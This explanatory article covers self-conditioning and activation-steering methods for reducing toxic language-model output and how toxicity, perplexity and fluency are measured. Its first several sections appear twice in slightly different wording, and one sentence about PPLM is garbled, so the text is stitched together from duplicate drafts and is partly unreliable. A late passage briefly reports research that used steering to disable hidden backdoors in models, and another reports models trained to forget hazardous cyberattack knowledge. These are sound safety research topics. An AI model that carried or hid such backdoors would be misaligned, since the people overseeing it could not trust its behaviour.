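# Self-conditioning pretrained language models to reduce harmful output without retraining

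## What self-conditioning is and what it needs

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers pretrain it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. The model learns grammar and facts from this text, but it also learns insults and slurs, which it can produce even when nobody asks for them. Self-conditioning is a family of methods for reducing such output by using what the model already contains to steer what it writes, without further training.

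Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, used "self-conditioning" to mean finding units inside a model that track a concept, then fixing their values while the model generates text. From here on, the term covers any method that steers a model's output without training the model, using its own units, activations or judgements.

### From tokens to text

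A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a number (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A sampling program draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text x is therefore a product with one term per token:

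p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer takes in the vectors, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes new vectors to the next layer. The model computes the logits from the last layer's vectors. Each coordinate of a layer's output is called a unit, or neuron. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given token, and a layer's activation is the whole vector it produces. Even GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards, has many units; Suau and colleagues analysed 414,720 of them.

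Whatever the network has worked out about the text so far has to pass through the activations on its way to the logits. So there are two obvious places to intervene while the model runs, the activations and the token probabilities that come out at the end. (Some changes to activations have an exact equivalent in a fixed edit of the weights, the numbers that training set. If someone can compute that edit without training, it counts as self-conditioning too.)

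### Why harmless prompts lead to toxic text

If a phrase often precedes a slur on the web, a model that predicts web text well gives the slur some probability after that phrase. The training objective doesn't mark the slur as unwanted.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured toxicity in both training text and model output using Perspective API, a commercial classifier that defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. It found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus were toxic, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive forums when collecting it. In an open replica of the corpus, the figure was 2.1%. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) later found that 2.1–4.1% of the content in three larger web collections (Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb)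 was toxic. The two ranges are similar partly by coincidence, since Mendu and colleagues also counted content such as fraud guides and health disinformation.

Even a chance of a few per cent that a completion will be toxic adds up over repeated sampling. Gehman and colleagues cut 100,000 web sentences in half and had GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of CTRL complete each first half 25 times, in up to 20 tokens. When the first half was not toxic, the chance of at least one toxic completion in 25 was 44% to 60%, depending on the model. For GPT-3 it was 50%, which implies an average of roughly 3% or more per completion.

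Those numbers are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. The experimenters drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so many of the harmless-looking openings were the first halves of toxic sentences. Some had recognisable features, such as an opening quotation mark or the words "full of". The models were also base models, trained only to predict text, whereas most people now use instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. Even so, the likely continuations of a clean prompt can include toxic ones.

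### The equation behind the methods

Suppose someone wants text with a property c, say "not toxic". Write y for the label that a text deserves. Then

p(x | y=c) ∝ p(y=c | x) p(x)

The left side is the probability of the text x given that it has the property. On the right, p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the text without any conditioning, which keeps the output fluent. The other factor, p(y=c | x), is the probability that the text x has the property, which a perfect toxicity detector would supply. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products of the two factors must be rescaled to sum to one over all candidate texts. The formula is Bayes' rule without the normalizing constant.

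In an invented example with two candidate continuations, the model gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. A detector estimates the chance of being non-toxic at 0.2 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Multiplying each continuation's two probabilities gives 0.12 and 0.36, which rescale to 0.25 and 0.75, so the second continuation is now more likely.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called this kind of combination a product of experts, because a text that scores near zero with either factor scores near zero overall. (The word "expert" gets around in this literature. For Hinton it is a factor in a product, for Suau and colleagues an expert unit is a single neuron that predicts a concept, and in one method below an expert is an entire second language model.)

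The pretrained model already provides p(x), so only p(y=c | x) is missing. Earlier methods supplied it from outside the model. Suau and colleagues hypothesised that it already exists inside. A network that predicts text well has to represent what the text is about, so some of its units should work as concept detectors, and the model should use those same units when it generates text. Pushing the units to the values they take when the concept is present would then raise p(y=c | x) and, if the push is small, leave p(x) nearly unchanged. Forcing 200 of GPT-2 Large's units towards the concept "bird" was too large a push. Although these were less than 0.05% of the units analysed, the output broke down into repetitions of the word "bird".

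It is easy to check whether some units predict a concept and whether forcing them changes the text. Neither result would establish the hypothesis's stronger claim, that those units contain a separate factor by which the model multiplies. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, report a criticism by Wang and Veitch, who found that optimised edits at random places in a network can also be very effective. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the concept is located where the edit was made. This may not matter much to someone who only wants less toxic text, but it matters for predicting what else an intervention will disturb.

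Suau and colleagues tested adding concepts and balancing the genders of pronouns. They did not test toxicity, and they reported that setting expert units to zero failed to remove a concept, so using the idea against toxic text took further work.

### Two families

One family of methods changes the model's activations. The user runs the model on sentences with and without the harmful content, finds the units or the direction in a layer's activations that separate the two groups, and alters those activations on new text. The alteration may damp particular units or add a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to a layer. Some interventions apply the same change throughout, while conditional ones depend on whether the current text shows the unwanted property. Wehner and colleagues survey this family, along with some related methods that do involve training, under the name representation engineering.

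The other family of methods changes token probabilities rather than activations, using the model's own predictions of harmful text. A model trained on a lot of abusive text can predict such text fairly well, so the user runs it twice on the same text, once as usual and once with an added sentence that makes a harmful continuation more likely. Tokens that gain probability in the second run are suspect, and the user lowers their probability in the first.

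Wehner and colleagues criticize contrasting predictions in this way because it needs more than one pass through the model per token and because it shifts the output superficially, without changing the internal representations. The extra passes are a real drawback. The second criticism seems weaker, at least when the aim is cleaner text rather than an understanding of the network, because changing the representations has no merit in itself if the text comes out the same.

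### Methods that bring in an outside model

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which changes activations, as self-conditioning does. The two methods differ in the source of p(y=c | x), which in PPLM is either a word list or a small trained classifier of about 1,000 parameters. At each token, PPLM runs the model forward and scores the result with the classifier. It then sends gradients back through the network to find which shift in the stored activations of earlier tokens would raise the score. It usually repeats the shift 3 to 10 times, with a penalty for drifting from the original model's distribution, before sampling a token. Gehman and colleagues timed this at 14 seconds per generation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

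PPLM is a borderline case, I would not call the border sharp, and the word-list version trains nothing at all.

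## What self-conditioning is and what it needs

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers produce a pretrained model by training one on a very large body of writing, most of it from the web, until it predicts well what comes next. Along with grammar and facts, the model learns the insults and slurs in that writing, and it can produce them when nobody has asked for them. Self-conditioning is a family of methods for making such output rarer. These methods steer what the model writes by using what it already contains, without further training.

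Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, used "self-conditioning" to mean finding units inside the model that track a concept and then fixing their values while the model generates text. From here on, the term is used more broadly for any method that steers a model's output with the model's own units, activations or judgements without training it.

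### From tokens to text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a number (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A sampling program draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text x is therefore a product with one term per token:

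p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer takes in the vectors, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes new vectors to the next layer. The last layer's vectors yield the logits. Each coordinate of a layer's output is a unit, or neuron. The number a unit produces for a given token is its activation, a term also used for the whole vector a layer produces. Suau and colleagues analysed 414,720 units in GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards.

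Whatever the network has worked out about the text so far has to pass through the activations on its way to the logits. So there are two obvious places to intervene while the model runs: the activations, and the token probabilities that come out at the end. (Some changes to activations have an exact equivalent in a fixed edit of the weights, the numbers that training set. If someone can compute that edit without training, it counts as self-conditioning too.)

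### Why harmless prompts lead to toxic text

If a phrase often precedes a slur on the web, a model that predicts web text well will give the slur some probability after that phrase. The training objective does not mark the slur as unwanted.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured toxicity in both training text and model output. They used Perspective API, a commercial classifier that defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. By that measure, 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus were toxic, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive forums when collecting it. In an open replica of the corpus, 2.1% were toxic. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) later found that 2.1–4.1% of the content in three web collections (Common Crawl, C4 and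 FineWeb) was toxic. The two ranges are similar partly by chance, since Mendu and colleagues also counted content such as fraud guides and health disinformation.

A few per cent chance of toxic text per completion adds up over repeated sampling. Gehman and colleagues cut 100,000 web sentences in half and had GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of a model called CTRL complete each first half 25 times, in up to 20 tokens. When the first half was not toxic, the chance of at least one toxic completion in 25 was 44% to 60%, depending on the model. For GPT-3 it was 50%, which implies an average chance of roughly 3% or more per completion.

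Those numbers are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. The experimenters drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so many of the harmless-looking openings were the first halves of toxic sentences. The models were also base models, trained only to predict text. Most people now use instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. Even so, a clean prompt can have toxic text among its likely continuations.

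### The equation behind the methods

Suppose someone wants text with a property c, say "not toxic". Write y for the label that a text deserves. Then

p(x | y=c) ∝ p(y=c | x) p(x)

The left side is the probability of the text x among texts that have the property. On the right, p(x) is the probability that the model generates x without this restriction, and this factor keeps the output fluent. The other factor, p(y=c | x), is the probability that x has the property. If the property is toxicity, a perfect toxicity detector would supply this probability. The formula is Bayes' rule without its constant, so the two sides are proportional (∝). Multiplying the two factors for every candidate text and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the left side.

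In an invented example, the model gives one continuation a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. A detector puts the chance of being non-toxic at 0.2 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Multiplying the two probabilities for each continuation gives 0.12 and 0.36, which rescale to 0.25 and 0.75, so the second continuation is now more likely.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called this kind of combination a product of experts. A text that scores near zero on either factor scores near zero overall. (The word "expert" gets around in this literature. For Hinton it is a factor in a product, for Suau's group an expert unit is a single neuron that predicts a concept, and in one method below an expert is an entire second language model.)

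The pretrained model provides p(x), but earlier methods got p(y=c | x) from outside the model. Suau and colleagues hypothesised that it already exists inside the model, where some units detect a concept and the model uses those same units when it writes. Setting these units to the values they take when the concept is present would then raise p(y=c | x) and, if the change is small, leave p(x) nearly unchanged. But forcing 200 of GPT-2 Large's units towards the concept "bird", less than 0.05% of those analysed, made the model repeat the word "bird" over and over.

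It is easy to check that some units predict a concept and that forcing them changes the text. Neither result establishes the hypothesis's stronger claim, that those units contain a separate factor by which the model multiplies. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reports a criticism by Wang and Veitch, who found that optimised edits at random places in a network can also be very effective. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the concept is located where the edit was made. This may not matter much to someone who only wants less toxic text, but it does matter for predicting what else an intervention will disturb.

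This evidence also does not directly address toxicity. Suau and colleagues tested adding concepts and balancing how often "he" and "she" appear in the output, and they reported that setting expert units to zero did not effectively remove a concept.

### Two families

One family of methods changes the model's activations. The user runs the model on sentences with and without the harmful content, finds which units or which direction in a layer's activations separates the two groups, and changes those activations when the model processes new text. The change may damp particular units or add a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to a layer's activations. In a conditional intervention, the size of the change depends on whether the current text shows the unwanted property. Wehner and colleagues survey these methods, along with some related ones that involve training, under the name representation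 engineering.

The other family of methods leaves the activations alone and changes token probabilities, using the model's own predictions of harmful text. A model trained on a lot of abusive text can predict it fairly well, so the user can run the model twice on the same text, once as usual and once with an added sentence that makes a harmful continuation more likely. Tokens that gain probability in the second run may be harmful, so the user lowers their probability in the first.

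Wehner and colleagues object that contrasting predictions in this way needs more than one pass through the model per token and that it shifts the output superficially, without changing the internal representations. The extra passes are a real drawback, but the second objection seems weaker, at least when the aim is cleaner text rather than an understanding of the network.

### Methods that bring in an outside model

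*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM. Like self-conditioning, PPLM changes activations, but it gets p(y=c | x) from either a word list or a small trained classifier of about 1,000 parameters. At each token, it runs the model forward and scores the result with the classifier. It then sends gradients back through the network to find which shift in the stored activations of earlier tokens would raise the score. It repeats the shift 3 to 10 times, with a penalty for drifting from the original model's distribution, before sampling a token. Gehman and colleagues timed this at 14 seconds per generation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. PPLM is a borderline case because its classifier takes the model's own activations as input and the word-list version requires no training.

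In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) adjusted the model's output probabilities without changing the inside of the network. They trained a classifier to predict, from an unfinished text, whether the finished text would have the desired attribute. At each step, the method takes the model's 200 most likely next tokens, multiplies the probability of each by the classifier's output for the text with that token added, and rescales the results. This applies the equation above one token at a time. The classifier can need a lot of data. For a test on rhyming couplets, they trained it on 10 million passages sampled from GPT-2 Medium.

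In Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, the outside knowledge comes from two more language models.

 They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic online comments (the expert) and another on toxic ones (the anti-expert). With z, z⁺ and z⁻ for the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the next token comes from

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

A token's score rises when the expert's logit exceeds the anti-expert's and falls when it is lower, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The full training sets held about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments, but a version trained on only about 650 toxic comments still cut toxicity substantially. Liu and colleagues also tried using the base model as the expert, which turns the sum into (1 + α)z − αz⁻. The arithmetic of self-conditioning is close to this, but the base model, run on a prompt that invites toxicity,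 also replaces the anti-expert, so no outside model is needed.

Outside models have the advantage of being portable. A FUDGE classifier works with any model that splits text into the same tokens, while expert units belong to one network, so a user has to find them again for each new model. For GPT-2, that search took Suau and colleagues about 37 seconds with a graphics processor.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

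Prompting changes only the input. The user adds an instruction, such as a request for polite language, and needs no access to the model's internals. The instruction takes up room in the context window, which is the text the model can process at once, and there is no setting to adjust how strongly it affects the output.

Fine-tuning continues the gradient training, either on the model's weights or on small added ones such as LoRA adapters. It also needs different data from the activation methods. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), which compares several methods, the activation methods used 356 highly toxic texts and 379 clean ones, and the two sets did not need to match. Random clean sentences were unsuitable for fine-tuning because the model had to learn to follow a toxic opening with a clean continuation, so the experimenters selected 455 texts that change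 from toxic to clean in the middle. *CausalDetox* (2026) combines the two approaches. It fine-tunes a few selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, and then steers the result, though only the steering is self-conditioning.

### What the user needs

To use methods that change activations, the user must be able to read and overwrite the model's activations while it runs. Methods that use the model's own judgement require access to token probabilities and some control over sampling.

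Most methods also need labelled sentences, though not many. Most of the papers Wehner and colleagues surveyed used 100 to 1,000 samples, and Suau and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 sentences with each concept and a similar range without it. The labels depend on a definition of the harm, which is the easiest requirement to overlook. If they come from a classifier that overrates toxicity in African American English, as Gehman and colleagues warn that existing detectors do, the intervention may well make the model less likely to produce that dialect too.

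Customers of a closed model usually cannot meet the access requirement, because the provider sends back text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few top tokens, but not the activations. Methods that use token probabilities have occasionally worked under these limits. In 2021 Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which at the time returned the top 100 log-probabilities at each step. A closed model's developer has the weights and can meet the requirement, but Wehner and colleagues found only one study on a proprietary state-of-the-art model in the literature up to August 2024, Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Of the 229 experiments they counted, 164 used models without preference training, and most of the models had between 3 and 10 billion parameters.

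Anyone who can overwrite a model's activations can usually fine-tune it too, so the practical case for self-conditioning depends on it needing less compute and on the user being able to turn it down or off.

### Toxic language is one harm among several

Most experiments on reducing harm this way concern toxic language, and recent work such as *CausalDetox* and *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) still includes toxicity tests on open-weight models. Mendu and colleagues distinguish five categories of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (which includes disinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. They say *RealToxicityPrompts* covers only hate and sexual content. When they ran Perspective API on web pages that experts had labelled across all five categories, it caught 51% of the toxic ones.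 An intervention built from rude sentences may do nothing to prevent calm, well-written instructions for self-harm, and a toxicity score could easily miss them.

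## Measuring harmful output and lost fluency

Experiments on self-conditioning need to measure at least harm and writing quality, because a model can get a very low toxicity score by producing useless text, such as nothing but full stops. Researchers usually measure both with automatic tests, which are practical to run on hundreds of thousands of texts but make errors large enough to change which method looks best.

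### How a toxicity test works

Much of this work prompts models with half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. The dataset has 99,016 of these prompts, averaging about 12 tokens. Gehman and colleagues counted a prompt as toxic if Perspective API scored it above 0.5, which gave 21,744 toxic and 77,272 non-toxic prompts. Their original protocol generates 25 continuations per prompt, so Perspective API has to score almost 2.5 million texts.

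Two metrics summarize the 25 scores for each prompt. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. For example, if two prompts had three continuations each, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the first prompt and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 for the second, the expected maximum toxicity would be 0.55, the average of 0.7 and 0.4. The toxicity probability would be 0.5, because only the first prompt has a continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

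*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that a Perspective score estimates the probability that a text is toxic. A mild insult and a violent threat can both score 0.95, so "expected maximum toxicity", which is computed from these scores, does not measure how nasty the worst text is, though its name suggests it does.

Both numbers also depend on how many continuations the tester draws. If each continuation has a 3% chance of being toxic, the chance of getting at least one toxic continuation is 26% in 10 tries and 53% in 25. This may have given PPLM, the gradient-based method described earlier, an unfair advantage. In describing their method, Gehman and colleagues report drawing 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM because it was so slow, but the caption to their results lists 25 for every method. If 10 is right, PPLM had fewer chances to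 produce toxic text than the methods it beat.

Results for toxic and non-toxic prompts are worth separating because an average over the whole set mostly reflects the non-toxic prompts, which make up 78% of it. To avoid toxicity after a toxic prompt, the model has to depart from the prompt's tone. Plain GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of toxic prompts, compared with 48% of non-toxic ones.

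Toxicity scores also depend on how tokens are sampled. Sampling programs often ignore unlikely tokens, for example by drawing only from the k most likely ones (top-k sampling). In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) tried different values of k with GPT-2 Large and CTRL. A larger k made the output more toxic on ordinary creative-writing prompts but less toxic on very toxic prompts. They attribute this to toxic tokens being unlikely after an ordinary prompt and likely after a toxic one. Two papers that sample differently can therefore get different scores for the same model, and no simple correction will fix this because the direction of the effect depends on the prompts.

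Welbl and colleagues noticed a smaller problem with stopping at 20 tokens, which can cut a word short and leave a fragment such as "ass" that sets off the classifier. They also found that human and automatic ratings tended to agree better on longer continuations.

### Replacing Perspective API

Perspective API runs on its owner's servers, and the owner can change it or switch it off. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced it with a public classifier, a version of the language model RoBERTa that others had trained further to label toxic comments. Anyone can download the same weights and repeat the test. To save time, Suau and colleagues also used only 5,000 of the prompts, chosen at random.

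They report an AUROC of 0.98 for the new classifier. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 between the new classifier and Perspective API. Kappa measures how often two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

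κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.66 counts as substantial agreement, but it leaves a lot of room. Suppose each classifier flags 10% of texts. Chance agreement is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and a kappa of 0.66 means that they agree on about 94% of texts. That sounds close, but of the texts that one classifier flags, the other passes about three in ten. (The 10% is invented; the real rate depends on the model and the prompts.)

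Readers therefore can't directly compare a toxicity of 20% under Perspective API with 20% under RoBERTa. Ratios such as "half as toxic as the original model" are probably more comparable across classifiers, provided the intervention doesn't shift the output towards texts on which the classifiers disagree.

Even scores from the same classifier may not be comparable. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* also uses this RoBERTa classifier, but it takes its test prompts from a different collection, designed to provoke toxic answers, and reports the share of harmless continuations, so a higher score is better.

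### What human raters found

Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective API's judgements with their own on 100 web documents and 100 texts written by GPT-2. They agreed with it on 88% of the web documents but only 80% of the GPT-2 texts. Jigsaw developed the API for comments that people post, but toxicity tests use it to score machine-written continuations.

In a larger check in 2021, Welbl and colleagues reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by filtering its training data, filtering its output, using PPLM, and combining these methods. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per setting. The raters agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On average, human and automatic scores fell together, so the methods did reduce the toxicity people perceived. But after strong interventions, most of the continuations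 that Perspective API still scored above 0.75 were not toxic according to the raters.

When an intervention makes toxic text rarer, a larger share of a classifier's flags are likely to be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 continuations are toxic, and a classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 20 of the 900 harmless ones. About 18% of its flags are wrong. If an intervention reduces the number of toxic continuations to 5 and the error rates stay the same, the classifier catches four or five of them and flags about 22 harmless ones, so more than 80% of its flags are wrong.

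From then on, the score falls mainly when the model stops writing harmless texts that the classifier mislabels as toxic. In Welbl and colleagues' study, many of these texts mentioned minority identities. Of the texts scoring above 0.5 from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Very low toxicity scores are therefore hard to interpret, and a drop from 2% to 1% may not be an improvement.

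Those results concern 2021 classifiers and small models. Newer checks are more encouraging, though narrower. In *Whispering Experts*, human annotators found text produced with its method, AurA, about half as toxic as the original model's. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, from 2026, relies mainly on a large language model as a judge, which scores each text 0, 1 or 2. Its authors also rated 200 texts for toxicity without knowing which method had produced them. Their scores matched the judge's on 172 texts and never differed by two points, for a weighted kappa of 0.856. For fluency, which they rated on 1,200 other texts, kappa was 0.620. The judge seems good at detecting toxicity and noticeably worse at assessing fluency. A single agreement figure can't show whether the errors fall mainly on texts about particular groups, so the 2021 worry about identity terms remains.

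### Perplexity and its three uses

The usual measure of quality is perplexity. For a text of T tokens, it is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

The exponent is the loss, the average negative log-probability per token. A model that gave every token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better, but what this implies about an intervention depends on which model makes the predictions and where the text came from.

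**The altered model scores fixed clean text.** Experimenters take text that people wrote, such as Wikipedia articles, and compute its perplexity before and after the intervention. The number should hardly move. Gehman and colleagues did this with held-out web text, on which GPT-2 had a perplexity of 18.04 and the altered versions had 18.13 to 19.00. They concluded that the reduction in toxicity didn't weaken the model, but their table has no row for PPLM, their strongest method on toxic prompts. When Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured PPLM on non-toxic tweets in White-Aligned English, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1. (Some of that increase probably came from training PPLM's classifier on comments and testing on tweets.)

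This use of perplexity doesn't measure how the altered model's mistakes can build up when it writes a paragraph by itself. At each step, the model predicts one token after a passage that a person wrote, so its own mistakes never enter the context.

**The altered model scores toxic text.** Perplexity should rise here, because the intervention is meant to make such text less likely. *Whispering Experts* uses comments in six categories, including threats, insults and identity hate. Perplexity on toxic text should be reported alongside perplexity on clean text, since an intervention that damaged the model overall would raise both. The loss of Welbl and colleagues' most strictly filtered model roughly follows the desired pattern, rising by 34% on the most toxic documents and by 7% on the least toxic.

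**A separate, unaltered model computes the perplexity of the text that the altered model generates.** The altered model can't be used for this because the intervention has changed its probabilities, and the experiment is designed to study those changes. Low perplexity is supposed to mean that the text is fluent.

Papers often call all three of these "perplexity", sometimes without much explanation, so it helps to check which one a paper reports before deciding whether an increase is an improvement.

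### Why repetition scores well

Once a sentence starts repeating itself, the next word is easy to predict. For example, in "the dog ran and the dog ran and the dog ran", an outside model might give "dog" a probability of 0.01 at its first appearance, the other three new words 0.1 each, and the seven repeated words 0.8 each. These probabilities are invented and assume one token per word. Their logarithms add up to −13.08, an average of −1.19 over the 11 words, so the perplexity is exp(1.19), or about 3.3.

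A normal sentence, "the dog ran past the gate and hid under our car", also has 11 words. If "dog" again gets a probability of 0.01 and every other word gets 0.1, the logarithms add up to −27.63 and the perplexity is about 12.3. That is almost four times the perplexity of the stuck sentence, so the stuck sentence scores better.

The type-token ratio catches the difference. It is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words:

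- "the dog ran and the dog ran and the dog ran": 4 / 11 = 0.36
- "the dog ran past the gate and hid under our car": 10 / 11 = 0.91

The ratio is a crude measure. It falls with length because long texts reuse words like "the", so a fair comparison needs texts of similar length. A random list of different words gets a perfect 1. Experimenters usually compute the ratio within each continuation and then average, so a model that answered every prompt with the same varied sentence would also score well. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, which found that perplexity tracks fluency poorly, checks for this last problem by turning each continuation into a vector that represents its meaning and measuring how similar the vectors are to one another.

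### Text by and about minority groups

An average perplexity can also hide larger increases on text by or about minority groups. Xu, Pathak and colleagues measured four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 on several kinds of non-toxic tweets. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities, about twice the increase on White-Aligned English. Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of African-American English and White-Aligned English tweets with those of plain GPT-2. The detoxified models did worse after the African-American English prompts, especially at staying on topic.

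They trace this to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mark it as toxic, and much real abuse mentions the minorities it attacks.

Welbl and colleagues found much the same when they filtered training data. The original model had nearly equal losses on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors (3.412 and 3.414), while the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Text about Hispanic Americans started with a lower loss than text about European Americans but had the largest increase of the ethnic groups tested.

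The toxicity classifier also introduced error. After filtering, prompts in African-American English still led to a toxic continuation more often than prompts in White-Aligned English according to Perspective API (22% against 14%), but human raters saw no clear difference between the two dialects.

None of these experiments tested self-conditioning, but the labelled sentences it relies on can carry the same bias. *Whispering Experts* takes its 2,500 sentences from comments in a Jigsaw dataset, and Xu, Pathak and colleagues trained their methods on another.

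Equal losses wouldn't prove that a method treats groups equally, either, because a method can block most texts about a group while barely raising the loss on them. Welbl and colleagues give a bound for methods that filter finished texts. If every text has at least a probability ε of passing the filter, the loss per token on a document of n tokens can rise by at most −(ln ε)/n. For a filter that blocks 19 of every 20 texts about women and nothing else, ε is 0.05, so the loss per token on a 100-token text rises by at most 0.03, which is a 3% increase in perplexity.

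### What multiple-choice tests miss

Papers often also test whether the model has kept its knowledge, commonly with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions on many school and professional subjects. Scoring usually compares the probabilities that the model gives to the offered answers, so the model never has to write a sentence. The score can therefore stay the same even if an intervention makes the model ramble or repeat itself after the first few words.

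In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues concluded in *Ghost Hunt* that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. They had used activation steering to try to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their models and goal differed from those in toxicity work, but a test that doesn't require written answers can miss this damage whatever the steering is for.

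*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports a milder case. Steering changed the personality traits that a judge model found in open-ended answers. A multiple-choice personality test showed weaker changes in the same direction.

Multiple-choice tests can also overstate a change. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied 23 models that others had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. The models' scores on 1,987 multiple-choice questions fell towards chance, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). But when Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, 14 of the models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions that the original model had got right. Multiple-choice scores are therefore weak evidence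 of whether a model has lost knowledge or still writes well. Having the model write answers and then judging them tests both directly.

### Choosing a strength

Most interventions have an adjustable strength, and each strength gives a different pair of toxicity and perplexity scores. The table shows invented scores for two hypothetical methods. Toxicity is the percentage of continuations that are toxic, and perplexity is the altered model's perplexity on clean text.

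| Strength | A: toxicity | A: perplexity | B: toxicity | B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10.0 | 40% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 30% | 10.2 | 38% | 10.3 |
| 2 | 22% | 10.8 | 31% | 10.8 |
| 3 | 19% | 11.9 | 16% | 11.8 |
| 4 | 17% | 14.5 | 12% | 13.0 |
| 5 | 20% | 31.0 | 11% | 19.0 |

A plot of toxicity against perplexity gives one trade-off curve for each method. Method A at strength 5 is not worth using, because strength 4 gives both lower toxicity and lower perplexity. The other settings trade one against the other, and the simplest way to choose among them is to set a limit on lost quality and then take the setting with the lowest toxicity within that limit. *Whispering Experts* does this for the methods that need tuning, allowing Wikipedia perplexity to rise by at most 2 points.

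Which of the two made-up methods is better depends on how much perplexity is allowed to rise. With a 2-point limit, both run at strength 3, and B produces less harmful output than A (16% against 19%). With a 1-point limit, both run at strength 2, and A produces less (22% against 31%). A paper that reported only A at strength 2 and B at strength 4 would make B look almost twice as good, although B's perplexity has risen by 3 points and A's by 0.8. Comparing the methods at equal strength would be no fairer in general, because the same strength can have an entirely different meaning in each method. A fair comparison uses equal perplexity or, better, the whole curves of harmful output against perplexity.

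A fixed limit on added perplexity also allows a larger relative increase in some models than in others. In *Whispering Experts*, the unaltered GPT-2 XL has a Wikipedia perplexity of 29.07 and MPT-30B has 5.72, so 2 extra points are an increase of 7% for GPT-2 XL and 35% for MPT-30B. Researchers should also choose the strength on different prompts from those used for the final score, or that score will partly reflect luck.

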